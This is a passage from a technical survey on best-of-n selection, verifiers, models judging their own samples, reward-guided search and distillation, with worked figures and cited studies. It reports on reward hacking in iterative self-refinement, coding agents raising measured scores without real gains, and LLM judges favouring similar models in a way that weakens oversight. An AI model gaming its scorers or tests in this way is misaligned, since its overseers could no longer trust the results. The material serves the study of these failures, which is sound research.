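Tests can also be inconsistent or too narrow. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11.3% of the problems in a smaller version of SWE-bench had tests that could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these tests accept only one output when the problem allows several.

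In mathematics, a matching final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school maths problems whose answers matched the reference, and found faulty reasoning in six. Three more, all for the same problem, matched a reference answer that was wrong. A larger model never produced that answer in 10,000 attempts.

When there is no reference answer, operators often use language models as judges, whose errors overlap. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to a set of competition problems passed at least six of eight judges, so adding judges would not filter out many of them.

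### Having a correct answer and finding it

Brown and colleagues also measured how much a good check helps. They drew up to 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition maths problems from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With 100 samples, 82.9% of problems had at least one solution with the right answer, and with 10,000 samples, 98.44% did. They then tried to pick the right answer without using the reference answer, by taking the most common answer, the one with the highest reward-model score, or a vote weighted by that score. Over the same range, the best result from these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

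The 98.44% probably overstates the model's ability, because a model can guess correctly by luck over thousands of attempts. Honovich and Levy (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, did as well or better on the same benchmark with far fewer attempts by listing likely answers. Still, the gap is too large to explain entirely by guessing, and when Brown and colleagues read the school maths solutions, what they found suggests that most matches there were genuine. Sampling helped much more where tests could be used to select a solution. On the smaller version of SWE-bench, 250 attempts raised the share of problems with a passing fix from 15.9% to 56%.

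With a learned verifier, accuracy can fall rather than level off as the number of samples grows. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and returned the solution with the highest estimate. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. The researchers suggested that larger searches were finding incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly, and they used 100 solutions in most of their experiments. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern with reward models a year later.

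The threshold recipe from the first section turns such a verifier into a pass-or-fail check, so raising the threshold increases the pressure but drawing more samples does not. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy at very strict thresholds depends only on how well the verifier separates right from wrong among its highest-scoring answers. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the same accuracy. Two verifiers that perform identically at lenient thresholds or small n can therefore perform very differently at strict thresholds or large n.

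### Proof checkers

Formal proof checking comes closest to a false-positive rate of zero. In a language such as Lean, every step of a proof is precise enough for a small program to check, and the operator can reject proofs that contain gaps or extra axioms. If f is zero, every accepted answer is correct no matter how small p is. Even if a model proves a theorem only once in 10,000 attempts on average, the proof that passes the check is valid.

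The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and that statement can misrepresent the question. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation of a problem involving subtraction may state a different problem. A translation whose assumptions contradict each other is worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Sampling more proofs can't fix a wrong statement, since every accepted proof would still answer the wrong question.

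Brown and colleagues suggest translating ordinary maths problems into Lean to make them checkable. If a model writes a new translation at each attempt, translation errors add to the false-positive rate, and selection favours errors that make the problem easier. Suppose 99% of translations are faithful, and the model proves those once in 10,000 attempts. The other 1% make the problem trivial, and the model proves half of them. Only about 2% of accepted proofs would then answer the original question. A person can prevent this by checking one translation before sampling begins and using it for every attempt. They only need to check the theorem's statement, which is usually much shorter than its proof.

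## Models that judge their own samples

Engineers often have the model that wrote the candidates rank them as well, because most questions have no independent checker like the ones used for proofs, and collecting human comparisons to train a reward model costs money. This *self-judged selection* needs no outside data, but whatever led the model to write a wrong answer may also lead it to rate that answer highly.

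### Four kinds of self-judging

A model, or a close relative of it, can judge its own samples in four main ways:

- The system ranks answers by the probability the model gave them as it wrote them, or by another measure of confidence. This selects for text that is typical of the model.
- The system takes a majority vote, also called self-consistency, and returns the most common final answer. This selects for the conclusion that the model reaches most often, whatever the reasoning.
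- The system shows the model each answer and asks for a verdict or a score. This selects for answers that look right to the model on a second reading.
- Engineers copy the model and train the copy as a reward model on human comparisons, much as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. This selects for what people preferred, as far as the copied network can detect it.

Of these, the reward model relies least on the model's own judgment, because its labels come from people. It may still inherit some blind spots from the network it was copied from, because a flaw that the original network barely represents is probably hard to learn from a limited number of comparisons.

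### Confidence and majority vote

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a computational explanation of how a model can improve its answers without new information. Finding the most probable complete answer to a prompt can be intractably hard, but computing the probability of an existing answer is easy. They define *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of, which improves accuracy if those answers also tend to be correct.

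One study sampled up to 50 answers per question on maths, logic and college science tasks and returned the one with the highest total probability. This beat a single random sample for every model on every task. Results were mixed against greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but each model improved on at least one task. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

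Accuracy sometimes fell as n grew, either because the model was poor at the task or because the rule picked short answers. Every extra token lowers a text's total probability, so the rule favoured brevity. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on school maths because the short answers left out the working.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a measure of confidence that doesn't depend much on length. For an answer of m tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, *self-certainty* is

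$$-\frac{1}{mV}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_{ij}\big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model gave to token j at position i. The value is zero if the model considered every token equally likely throughout, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Average log-probability, a more familiar measure, tended to favour long answers and ones that never reached a result.

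Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition maths problems. They also tried a weighted vote, in which the answer ranked r-th of N by self-certainty gets $(N-r+1)^{1.2}$ votes.

| Selection | Accuracy, 8 samples | Accuracy, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
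| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 58.9% | 64.1% |

Selecting answers by confidence alone did worse than voting, and combining the two gained less than a point over voting alone. Confidence is more useful for tasks such as programming, where voting is impossible because correct answers rarely match word for word. On such tasks, self-certainty beat greedy decoding on both models that Kang and colleagues tried.

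### When the judge shares the mistake

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose 30% of a model's samples for some problem are correct, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are spread over many other wrong answers. A single sample is right 30% of the time. A majority vote over 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, and over 1,000 samples almost never.

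Suppose the model grades its samples instead, and the system keeps drawing until one passes. The model accepts 90% of its correct answers, but it also accepts 60% of its answers with the common mistake because it has the same misconception when it grades. An independent judge accepts 5% of all wrong answers.

| Type of answer | Share of samples | Self-judge accepts | Independent judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
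| Correct | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Common mistake | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| Other mistakes | 30% | 5% | 5% |

The self-judge accepts 52.5% of all samples (27% correct, 24% with the common mistake and 1.5% with other mistakes), so 51% of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with 89% for the independent judge. Self-judging makes the common mistake slightly more frequent, from 40% of samples to 46% of accepted answers.

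Testing the judge on another model's answers could miss this weakness. If only one in 20 of the other model's mistakes were the common one, the judge would accept about 8% of that model's wrong answers, compared with 36% of its own.

Asking the model to grade each answer several times helps only in part. Treat each grading as the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two gradings. The average of k gradings then has an error variance of

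$$\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}.$$

More gradings shrink only the last term. With ρ = 0.5, ten gradings reduce the variance to 0.55σ², and no number can bring it below 0.5σ², the variance two independent gradings would give.

In the example, if the model passes a particular write-up of the common mistake because of its own misconception, it will probably pass that write-up again. If its verdicts instead vary at random between gradings, averaging them helps, because correct answers would pass 90% of their gradings and the common mistake only 60%.

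### Do models favour their own errors?

Early experiments looked at *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own text above text by people or other models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. All three tended to choose their own, most strongly when the other summary was written by a person.

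People didn't rate the quality of these summaries, so some of the preference may have been deserved. But when two models judged the same pairs, they chose their own summaries at rates that added up to more than 100%, which can't happen if both apply the same standard. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time, and when GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were fine-tuned to recognize their own work, their self-preference grew roughly in proportion to how well they recognized it. On one of the two article collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary.

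When a model judges its own best-of-n samples, a preference for its own writing that raises every score equally doesn't change their order. Self-preference does harm here only if the judge favours some of its own answers over better ones, or if it gives pass-or-fail verdicts and passes too many answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that better generators were also better judges, and that much of the capable models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on problems the judge got wrong, which are also the ones where best-of-n most needs a good judge.

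Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that make similar mistakes to its own, even when it isn't grading its own answers. Nine judges, without an answer key, graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The researchers measured similarity by how much more often two models chose the same option on multiple-choice versions of the questions than their accuracies would produce by chance. After controlling for accuracy, judges' scores still correlated with similarity, at 0.35 to 0.65. For instance, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

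*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this worsens selection, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. Its *verifier gain* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. In the example above, the gain is 21 points for the self-judge and 59 for the independent judge.

In one set of experiments, self-judging gave the smallest gains, judges from the same model family did slightly better, and judges from other families did best. Models that were better at solving the problems weren't better at improving their own answers. They accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own.

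Shared errors may not be the only reason models gain little from judging their own samples. A model that checks its work while writing has already removed many of the mistakes it can detect, so a second check has little left to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

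Self-judging can also go wrong when the judge's comments guide revisions. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge for five rounds of edits to 23 college application essays. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

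Sharing a conversation seems to have mattered more than sharing a model. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the editing history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. An operator who uses the same model to write and grade should therefore at least have it grade each answer in a fresh conversation.

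### When self-judging works

Despite these problems, self-judging raises accuracy on many tasks, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Solving a large sudoku may take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and blocks. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this advantage as the *generation–verification gap*, the change in average accuracy when a model filters or reweights its answers using its own grades. They drew 128 answers per question from pretrained models that had received no further training.

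The largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of four-by-four sudokus, and filtering added 17 points. The Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, even though a computer program can easily check such a grid. On school maths, medium-sized and large models improved if they wrote out their reasoning before grading, but the smallest did not.

On factual questions, however, no Qwen2 model gained as much as one point from its own grading, though the 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% of them correctly. Rereading a wrong answer won't supply a fact the model never learned. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on maths, logic and sudoku than on questions that test knowledge.

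Prompted self-grading therefore seems to work when checking needs a different and easier skill than answering, and the model has that skill but hasn't already used it while writing the answer. A majority vote instead needs the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. If the common mistake in the earlier example made up 20% of samples instead of 40%, and scattered mistakes 50% instead of 30%, a vote over 100 samples would be right about 92% of the time, although a single sample would still be right only 30% of the time.

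### Other judges and outside tests

The results from Lu and colleagues suggest using a judge from another model family. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tried a variant in which the judges solve the problem themselves instead of grading candidates. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidates per problem. Four models from different families, including Qwen3-235B, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer determined which candidate to return.

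| Selection | AIME 2024 (30 maths problems) | OlympiadBench (674 maths problems) | GPQA (198 science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B grades its own candidates | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Majority vote among the candidates | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Vote among the four models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selector | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

Self-grading did worse than a simple vote on all three benchmarks. The four-model vote did best, though the AIME result is based on only 30 problems. Some of the four-model vote's gain may come from adding stronger problem solvers rather than from the models making independent errors. Liu argues that independence is the main cause and reports that four different models beat 32 samples from one model.

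Even a varied panel can agree on a wrong answer. If M models each have accuracy a, their errors have correlation ρ, and each error has probability s of being the one mistake they share, Liu's formula for the chance that all of them make that mistake is

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)c+j}{c+j},\qquad c=\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

With four models, a = 0.6 and s = 0.5, this is 0.16% if their errors are independent and 1.2% if ρ = 0.5. In Liu's tests, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems and 3% of the GPQA questions. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten answer options, the figure was 14%, partly because mistakes are more likely to coincide when there are fewer possible answers.

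Models from different families may also be growing more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was much higher for models that share a developer or architecture, and for more accurate models. Goel and colleagues report a similar trend as models become more capable. If the judge in the earlier example accepted 30% of the common mistakes instead of 5%, the share of accepted answers that are correct would fall from 89% to 67%.

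The evidence from benchmark grading is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites recent studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, including one that adjusted for answer quality. *User as Code* (2026) tested seven systems that all used Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also graded their answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 then regraded them. The two judges ranked the systems identically on two benchmarks, but this doesn't rule out favouritism towards Gemini, which would have raised all seven scores. On one of the benchmarks, the judges also agreed almost perfectly on individual answers, so Gemini can't have been passing many answers there that Claude would reject.

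Combining several weak checks can help even when they all come from one model. Song and colleagues asked models to grade answers in three ways and kept only those that passed every check. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the gain was 3.65 points, compared with at most 2.5 for any single check. If both judges in the earlier example had to approve an answer, and their errors on any given type of answer were independent, 95% of accepted answers would be correct. The system would also reject 19% of correct answers and need about four draws per accepted answer, compared with two for the self-judge alone.

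Tests that run an answer provide information from outside the model. They give less protection if the same model also writes them, because a misconception that led to a wrong answer can also lead to wrong expected outputs.

A search can also exploit gaps in the tests. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly revised code to improve a measured score. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU programs and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms, the score rose without any gain on the real task. Repeated revision optimizes against a test more strongly than choosing among independent samples does, so these figures don't carry over directly to best-of-n.

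### The harm bound under self-judging

Taylor's factor-of-n bound on risk holds whoever judges the candidates. An operator accepts the extra risk to get better answers, but a model judging its own samples may not pick better ones. If its grades were unrelated to quality or harm, best-of-100 would be as good and as safe as a single draw but would use more than 100 times the compute.

Shared errors can also push harm close to the bound. The same error might cause a model to write a harmful answer once in 1,000 draws and then give that answer the top score. Best-of-100 would then return a harmful answer 9.5% of the time, just under the bound of 10%. If the judge's scores were unrelated to harm, the rate would stay at 0.1%.

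Majority voting, by contrast, practically eliminates rare wrong answers when another answer is common. A final answer that turns up once in 1,000 samples will then almost never win a vote over 100 samples. Voting can make common wrong answers more frequent, but an answer with base probability p can become at most 1/p times as likely, or 2.5 times for the 40% mistake. For questions with short, definite answers, voting is much safer against rare errors than one would expect from the factor of n. This protection doesn't extend to essays or programs, where every sample is different.

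The bound doesn't cover loops like the one in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, where the model revised each draft using the judge's comments instead of sampling a new one from the base policy.

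## Step-by-step search, reward-guided decoding and training on selected samples

In best-of-n, the model finishes every answer before the scorer selects one. Many systems instead select among partial answers and repeat the selection at every later step. Others train the model on the selected answers and then select again from the new model's answers. Both approaches reach high scores with far fewer samples than best-of-n. They also loosen the factor-of-n limit on harm, because that limit covers only a single selection from a single base policy.

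### Scoring an unfinished answer

To steer an answer while it is being generated, a system needs a *prefix scorer*, a network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the ideal prediction as the *value function* V, the average reward of the finished answer if the base policy generates the rest. In the simplest training method, the base policy generates many complete answers, and the scorer learns to predict each answer's reward from partial versions of it.

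*Reward-guided decoding* uses these predictions while the model writes. In the token-level version, the system adjusts the base probability D of each possible next token z:

$$\pi(z\mid y)\;\propto\;D(z\mid y)\,e^{V(y,z)/\lambda},$$

where y is the text so far and λ is a temperature, as in soft best-of-n. Suppose the base policy gives one token 80% and another 20%, and the predicted rewards are 0.3 and 0.7. At λ = 0.2, the chance of the second token rises from 20% to 65%.

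Mudgal and colleagues also propose block-wise best-of-n:

1. Draw n continuations of a fixed length, such as 16 tokens, from the base policy.
2. Score the text so far with each continuation added.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Repeat from the extended text until the answer ends.

If a block is as long as the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-n. With shorter blocks, the user can start reading after the first one instead of waiting for n complete answers.

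Beam search keeps several partial answers at once. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a version that scores K partial solutions after each reasoning step, keeps the best b, and extends each of those in K/b ways. Monte Carlo tree search can also return to a branch it had left, which takes more computation.

Particle methods replace the fixed cut-off with random sampling. The system extends N partial answers, called particles, by one step and weights each by its score. It then draws N of them at random in proportion to the weights, so a promising partial answer can be kept in several copies while a weak one usually disappears. A common weight is $e^{\Delta V/\lambda}$, where ΔV is the change in predicted reward since the last step. The product of these weights over a whole answer depends only on the first and last predictions.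 A mistaken score midway therefore cancels out when a later score corrects it, provided that a copy of the answer has survived. With enough particles, the output approaches the same exponentially reweighted policy as soft best-of-n.

### How the limits multiply

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it. One best-of-n selection can make a block at most n times as likely, so T selections can make the whole answer up to $n^T$ times as likely. The same reasoning gives $K^T$ for beam search and $N^T$ for particle methods, because at most K or N draws can extend any given partial answer at each step.

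KL divergence adds up instead of multiplying, since the log of a product is a sum. Beirami and colleagues prove that for block-wise best-of-n it is at most

$$\Big(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)\times(\text{average number of blocks in the selected answers}).$$

A scorer that favours long answers therefore raises this limit as well. Here are the limits for an answer of 20 blocks:

| Procedure | Text generated | Highest probability ratio | KL limit (nats) |
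|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 at each of 20 steps | 160 blocks, or 8 answers' worth | About 10¹⁸ | 24.1 |
| One selection among 8 whole answers | 8 answers | 8 | 1.2 |
| One selection among 160 whole answers | 160 answers | 160 | 4.1 |

These are upper limits, and most answers fall far below them. To become 10¹⁸ times as likely, an answer would need a rare, top-scoring block at all 20 steps. Its original probability would be so small that it would probably still never appear. As with whole answers, the KL limit is higher than the actual KL divergence when blocks are predictable.

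The larger danger comes from sequences of fairly ordinary steps. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the base policy has a one-in-four chance of taking a shortcut, that the scorer always ranks the shortcut highest, and that serious harm follows only if the system takes it every time. The base policy takes all 20 shortcuts less than once in a trillion runs. Best-of-8 sampling at every step raises the rate to 12% of runs, while choosing the best of 160 complete runs would keep it at about one in 7 billion.

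When trial runs are harmless, an operator can avoid multiplying the limit across steps by selecting only at the end. WebGPT did this with its 64 browsing sessions, which kept the limit at 64. A robot acting in the real world can't undo 63 attempts, so it has to select as it goes. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, the robot chose among up to 75 candidates as many as 40 times per run, which raised the limit to about 10⁷⁵, too high to restrict anything. Yet with an accurate simulator, the extra candidates more than halved the rate of rule violations. Below the limit, the results depend on the scorer.

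Token-level decoding shows this dependence most clearly. With an exact value function, its limit doesn't grow with the length of the answer at all. The value of the text so far equals the average value over the base policy's next tokens, so by Jensen's inequality the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to 1 divides them by at least $e^{V(y)/\lambda}$. Each token's probability ratio is then at most $e^{(V(y,z)-V(y))/\lambda}$. In the product over all tokens, everything cancels except the final reward r and the value $V_0$ before the first token:

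$$\text{probability ratio of the whole answer}\;\le\;e^{(r-V_0)/\lambda}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.2, this is at most 148. A learned scorer has errors that don't cancel, so if its predictions can be wrong by ε, each token can contribute an extra factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$. With ε = 0.02, the extra factor over 100 tokens can reach $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million.

### Why block-wise selection needs fewer samples

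Despite these ceilings, Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates per step. Beirami and colleagues report that block-wise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* helps explain this with an idealized case in which an answer consists of independent parts and its reward is the average of their rewards. If one could reweight probabilities exactly, reweighting the parts or the whole answer would give the same trade-off. But with sampling, selecting whole answers becomes inefficient as they get longer, because a lucky draw in one part usually comes with unlucky draws in others.

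Suppose an answer has 20 parts, and each adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1 to the total reward. Best-of-8 on each part raises the total by 28.5 on average. Best-of-8 on whole answers generates the same amount of text but raises the total by only 6.4, and it would take about 7 billion whole answers to gain 28.5. Selecting by part therefore needs far less computation for the same gain, but it doesn't reduce drift from the base model, since its KL divergence is 24 nats, compared with about 22 for best-of-7-billion.

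Real text has neither independent parts nor additive rewards, but the comparison suggests how to read the published results. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method for raising the lowest of several rewards. In a test on 1,024 prompts, choosing among four candidates every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 complete answers of 256 tokens. However, the block-wise method makes up to 16 selections per answer, so its KL limit is about 10 nats, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16, and the higher reward may simply reflect stronger optimization.

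Best-of-n's inefficiency has also helped limit drift, because few operators would generate the 60,000 answers per prompt that it needs to drift 10 nats from the base model. Block-wise best-of-8 can drift that far in nine blocks. Mudgal and colleagues kept their own comparisons below 10 nats because policies beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting.

### Beam search on maths problems

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on maths problems, using a reward model that scored each reasoning step. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels and allowed 4 to 256 generations per problem. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the number of generations grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search helped on harder problems, where the model rarely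 found the right answer unaided.

Newer models still have this problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply for the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than 2. Accuracy levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. Wider beams used more computation in every case but never produced a lasting improvement.

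*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies one likely cause, the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of noisy scores. It treats best-of-n as beam search with a single step. If eight continuations are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the top score is too high by 1.42 on average. In a longer search, this bias recurs at every step. Thrun and Schwartz described the same bias in 1993 in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning.

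Yu and colleagues examined what the search discarded. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of scorer. An *outcome* scorer estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and a *process* scorer judges whether each step is correct. They compared beam search with the same number of independent solutions, counting a problem as solved if any final solution was correct. The table shows beam search's lead or deficit in percentage points on competition maths with one of the models, DeepSeekMath.

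| Scorer and number of final solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, trained only on levels 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, beam search did worse than independent sampling, even though it examined eight candidates for every solution it kept and so had more text to choose from. The gap was largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, the ones search is supposed to help with.

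In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome scorer, the system at some step had partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer but discarded them all. A step-by-step search risks this mistake at every step, whereas selecting among whole answers risks it only once. A search that keeps at least one workable path 97% of the time at each step still has one after 20 steps only 54% of the time. Drawing up to 256 candidates for the first step didn't help much. It produced workable candidates on more problems, but the scorers' success in keeping one barely improved and sometimes fell.

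These results seem to conflict with Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps on harder problems, but the measures differ. Yu and colleagues count independent sampling as successful if any of 32 answers is correct, and an operator then needs a reliable final check to find that answer. Without one, a few good candidates from a search may be more useful than one correct answer among 31 wrong ones.

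### Planning with learned rewards

In robot control, repeated selection has done more damage. Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied a standard planning method on simulated robots in *Goodhart in the Planner*. The base policy is a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner draws 256 variations on the policy's next 20 actions, scores them with a small reward model trained on preference labels, and averages them, giving more weight to higher-scoring plans. The robot carries out only the first action of the averaged plan, then plans again. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the top plan, so this "hard" search is close to best-of-256 at every step.

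One task was to open a drawer. The imitating policy did so every time without any search, with an average true return of 898. Hard search on the true reward raised this to 1,090. Learned rewards gave these results:

| Labels used to train the reward model | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs labelled by a person | 851 (opened in 20 of 20 runs) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| 500 pairs labelled by a program | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) |
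| 2,000 pairs labelled by a program | 899 | 948 |

When the reward model was trained on human labels, hard search cut the true return by 76% compared with no search. The robot pulled at the air about 10 centimetres in front of the handle. Yet this reward model predicted held-out preferences correctly 97% of the time, the highest accuracy of any that Bakshi and Bose trained. The cause seems to be the 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. A planner compares slight variations on one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that a person finds hardest.

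Ordinary accuracy tests also did not reveal the weakness in the 500-label model. The model ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return.

Bakshi and Bose also split the difference between the planner's return and the base policy's into contributions from each step. On the drawer task, the selections themselves lowered the return by 151 points with 500 labels and by 373 with human labels, but raised it by 632 with the true reward. On a plate-sliding task, the selections helped on average, but the robot still did worse because of what happened after each 20-action plan ended, so a scorer can judge short plans correctly and still lead a robot into a bad position.

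A plain best-of-n version also lowered returns when its scorer had too little training data. Taking one slightly altered action at random gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Sampling 16 such actions and taking the one rated highest by a scorer trained on 500 pairs lowered these returns to 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, selection improved the return at every n tested.

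Search can also help, even with few labels. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 at every label budget. These experiments used small networks in simulation, mostly with 10 or 20 runs per setting, and the two authors supplied the human labels for the drawer task themselves. The results are good evidence that repeated selection can ruin a working policy, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in larger systems.

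As a remedy, Bakshi and Bose test the scorer on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and use the result to set the strength of the search. The worse the scorer orders the pairs, the weaker the search, and if the scorer does no better than chance, the planner stops searching. When the true reward supplied the correct order for this test, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks, but its returns were still 6% to 14% below those of the base policy without the planner.

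When Khattar and colleagues' robot chose among more candidates, it also had more runs with at least two unsafe actions that the simulator had rated as safe. This held for all three kinds of simulator error.

### Training on selected answers

Selection can also accumulate over training rounds. An engineer draws n answers to each prompt, trains the model to produce the winners, and repeats the process with the new model. Suppose the training is perfect, so that the new model has exactly the best-of-m distribution. If a fraction u of the base policy's answers score below some level, a fraction $u^m$ of the new model's answers do. Best-of-n on the new model then lowers this fraction to

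$$\big(u^m\big)^n=u^{mn},$$

which is exactly the result of best-of-mn on the original model. Four rounds of best-of-10 with one reward model therefore equal best-of-10,000, although the engineer draws only 40 answers per prompt. Quantilizers combine in the same way, since the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth.

An earlier section gave an example in which one answer in 1,000 is worth −5 but gets the top score. Here is what repeated training does to it:

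| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent n | KL (nats) | Chance of a severe error | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 1.47 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% | −1.97 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.21 | Almost 100% | −5.00 |

An engineer who checked only the first two rounds would see steady improvement. Each round also looks mild by itself, because it chooses among only ten answers.

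Even a single round of training on selected samples removes the need to draw n samples for every query, which is the aim of *BOND*. Engineers call this *distillation*, and Meta used it to fine-tune Llama 2 on best-of-n answers. Training a model to imitate the selected samples would reproduce the best-of-n distribution if data were unlimited, but with realistic amounts, Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement, and Amini and colleagues also got poor results.

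Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method learns from losers too. It takes the best and worst of n answers and trains the model to favour the best by the right margin. Under the exact best-of-n policy, the log odds between the two exceed those under the base policy by an average of

$$(n-1)\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\Big),$$

which is about 18 for n = 8. This tells the training how far to push. In a dialogue experiment with n = 8, the trained model won far more often against the base policy than models trained by other methods that changed answer length as little.

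Amini and colleagues instead minimize the KL divergence of the trained model from the best-of-n distribution. A simplified form of their objective is

$$(n-1)\times\text{average log rank}\;-\;\text{KL divergence from the base policy},$$

so n plays the role that the penalty strength plays in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a test that steered film reviews towards positive sentiment, best-of-n itself gave the best results, and their method came closest to it among the training methods.

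The factor-of-n limit may not hold after distillation, because the trained model generates new text from changed parameters instead of selecting from the base policy's samples. As the spiked policy showed, a model can exceed the limit even when it closely matches the best-of-n distribution in KL divergence.

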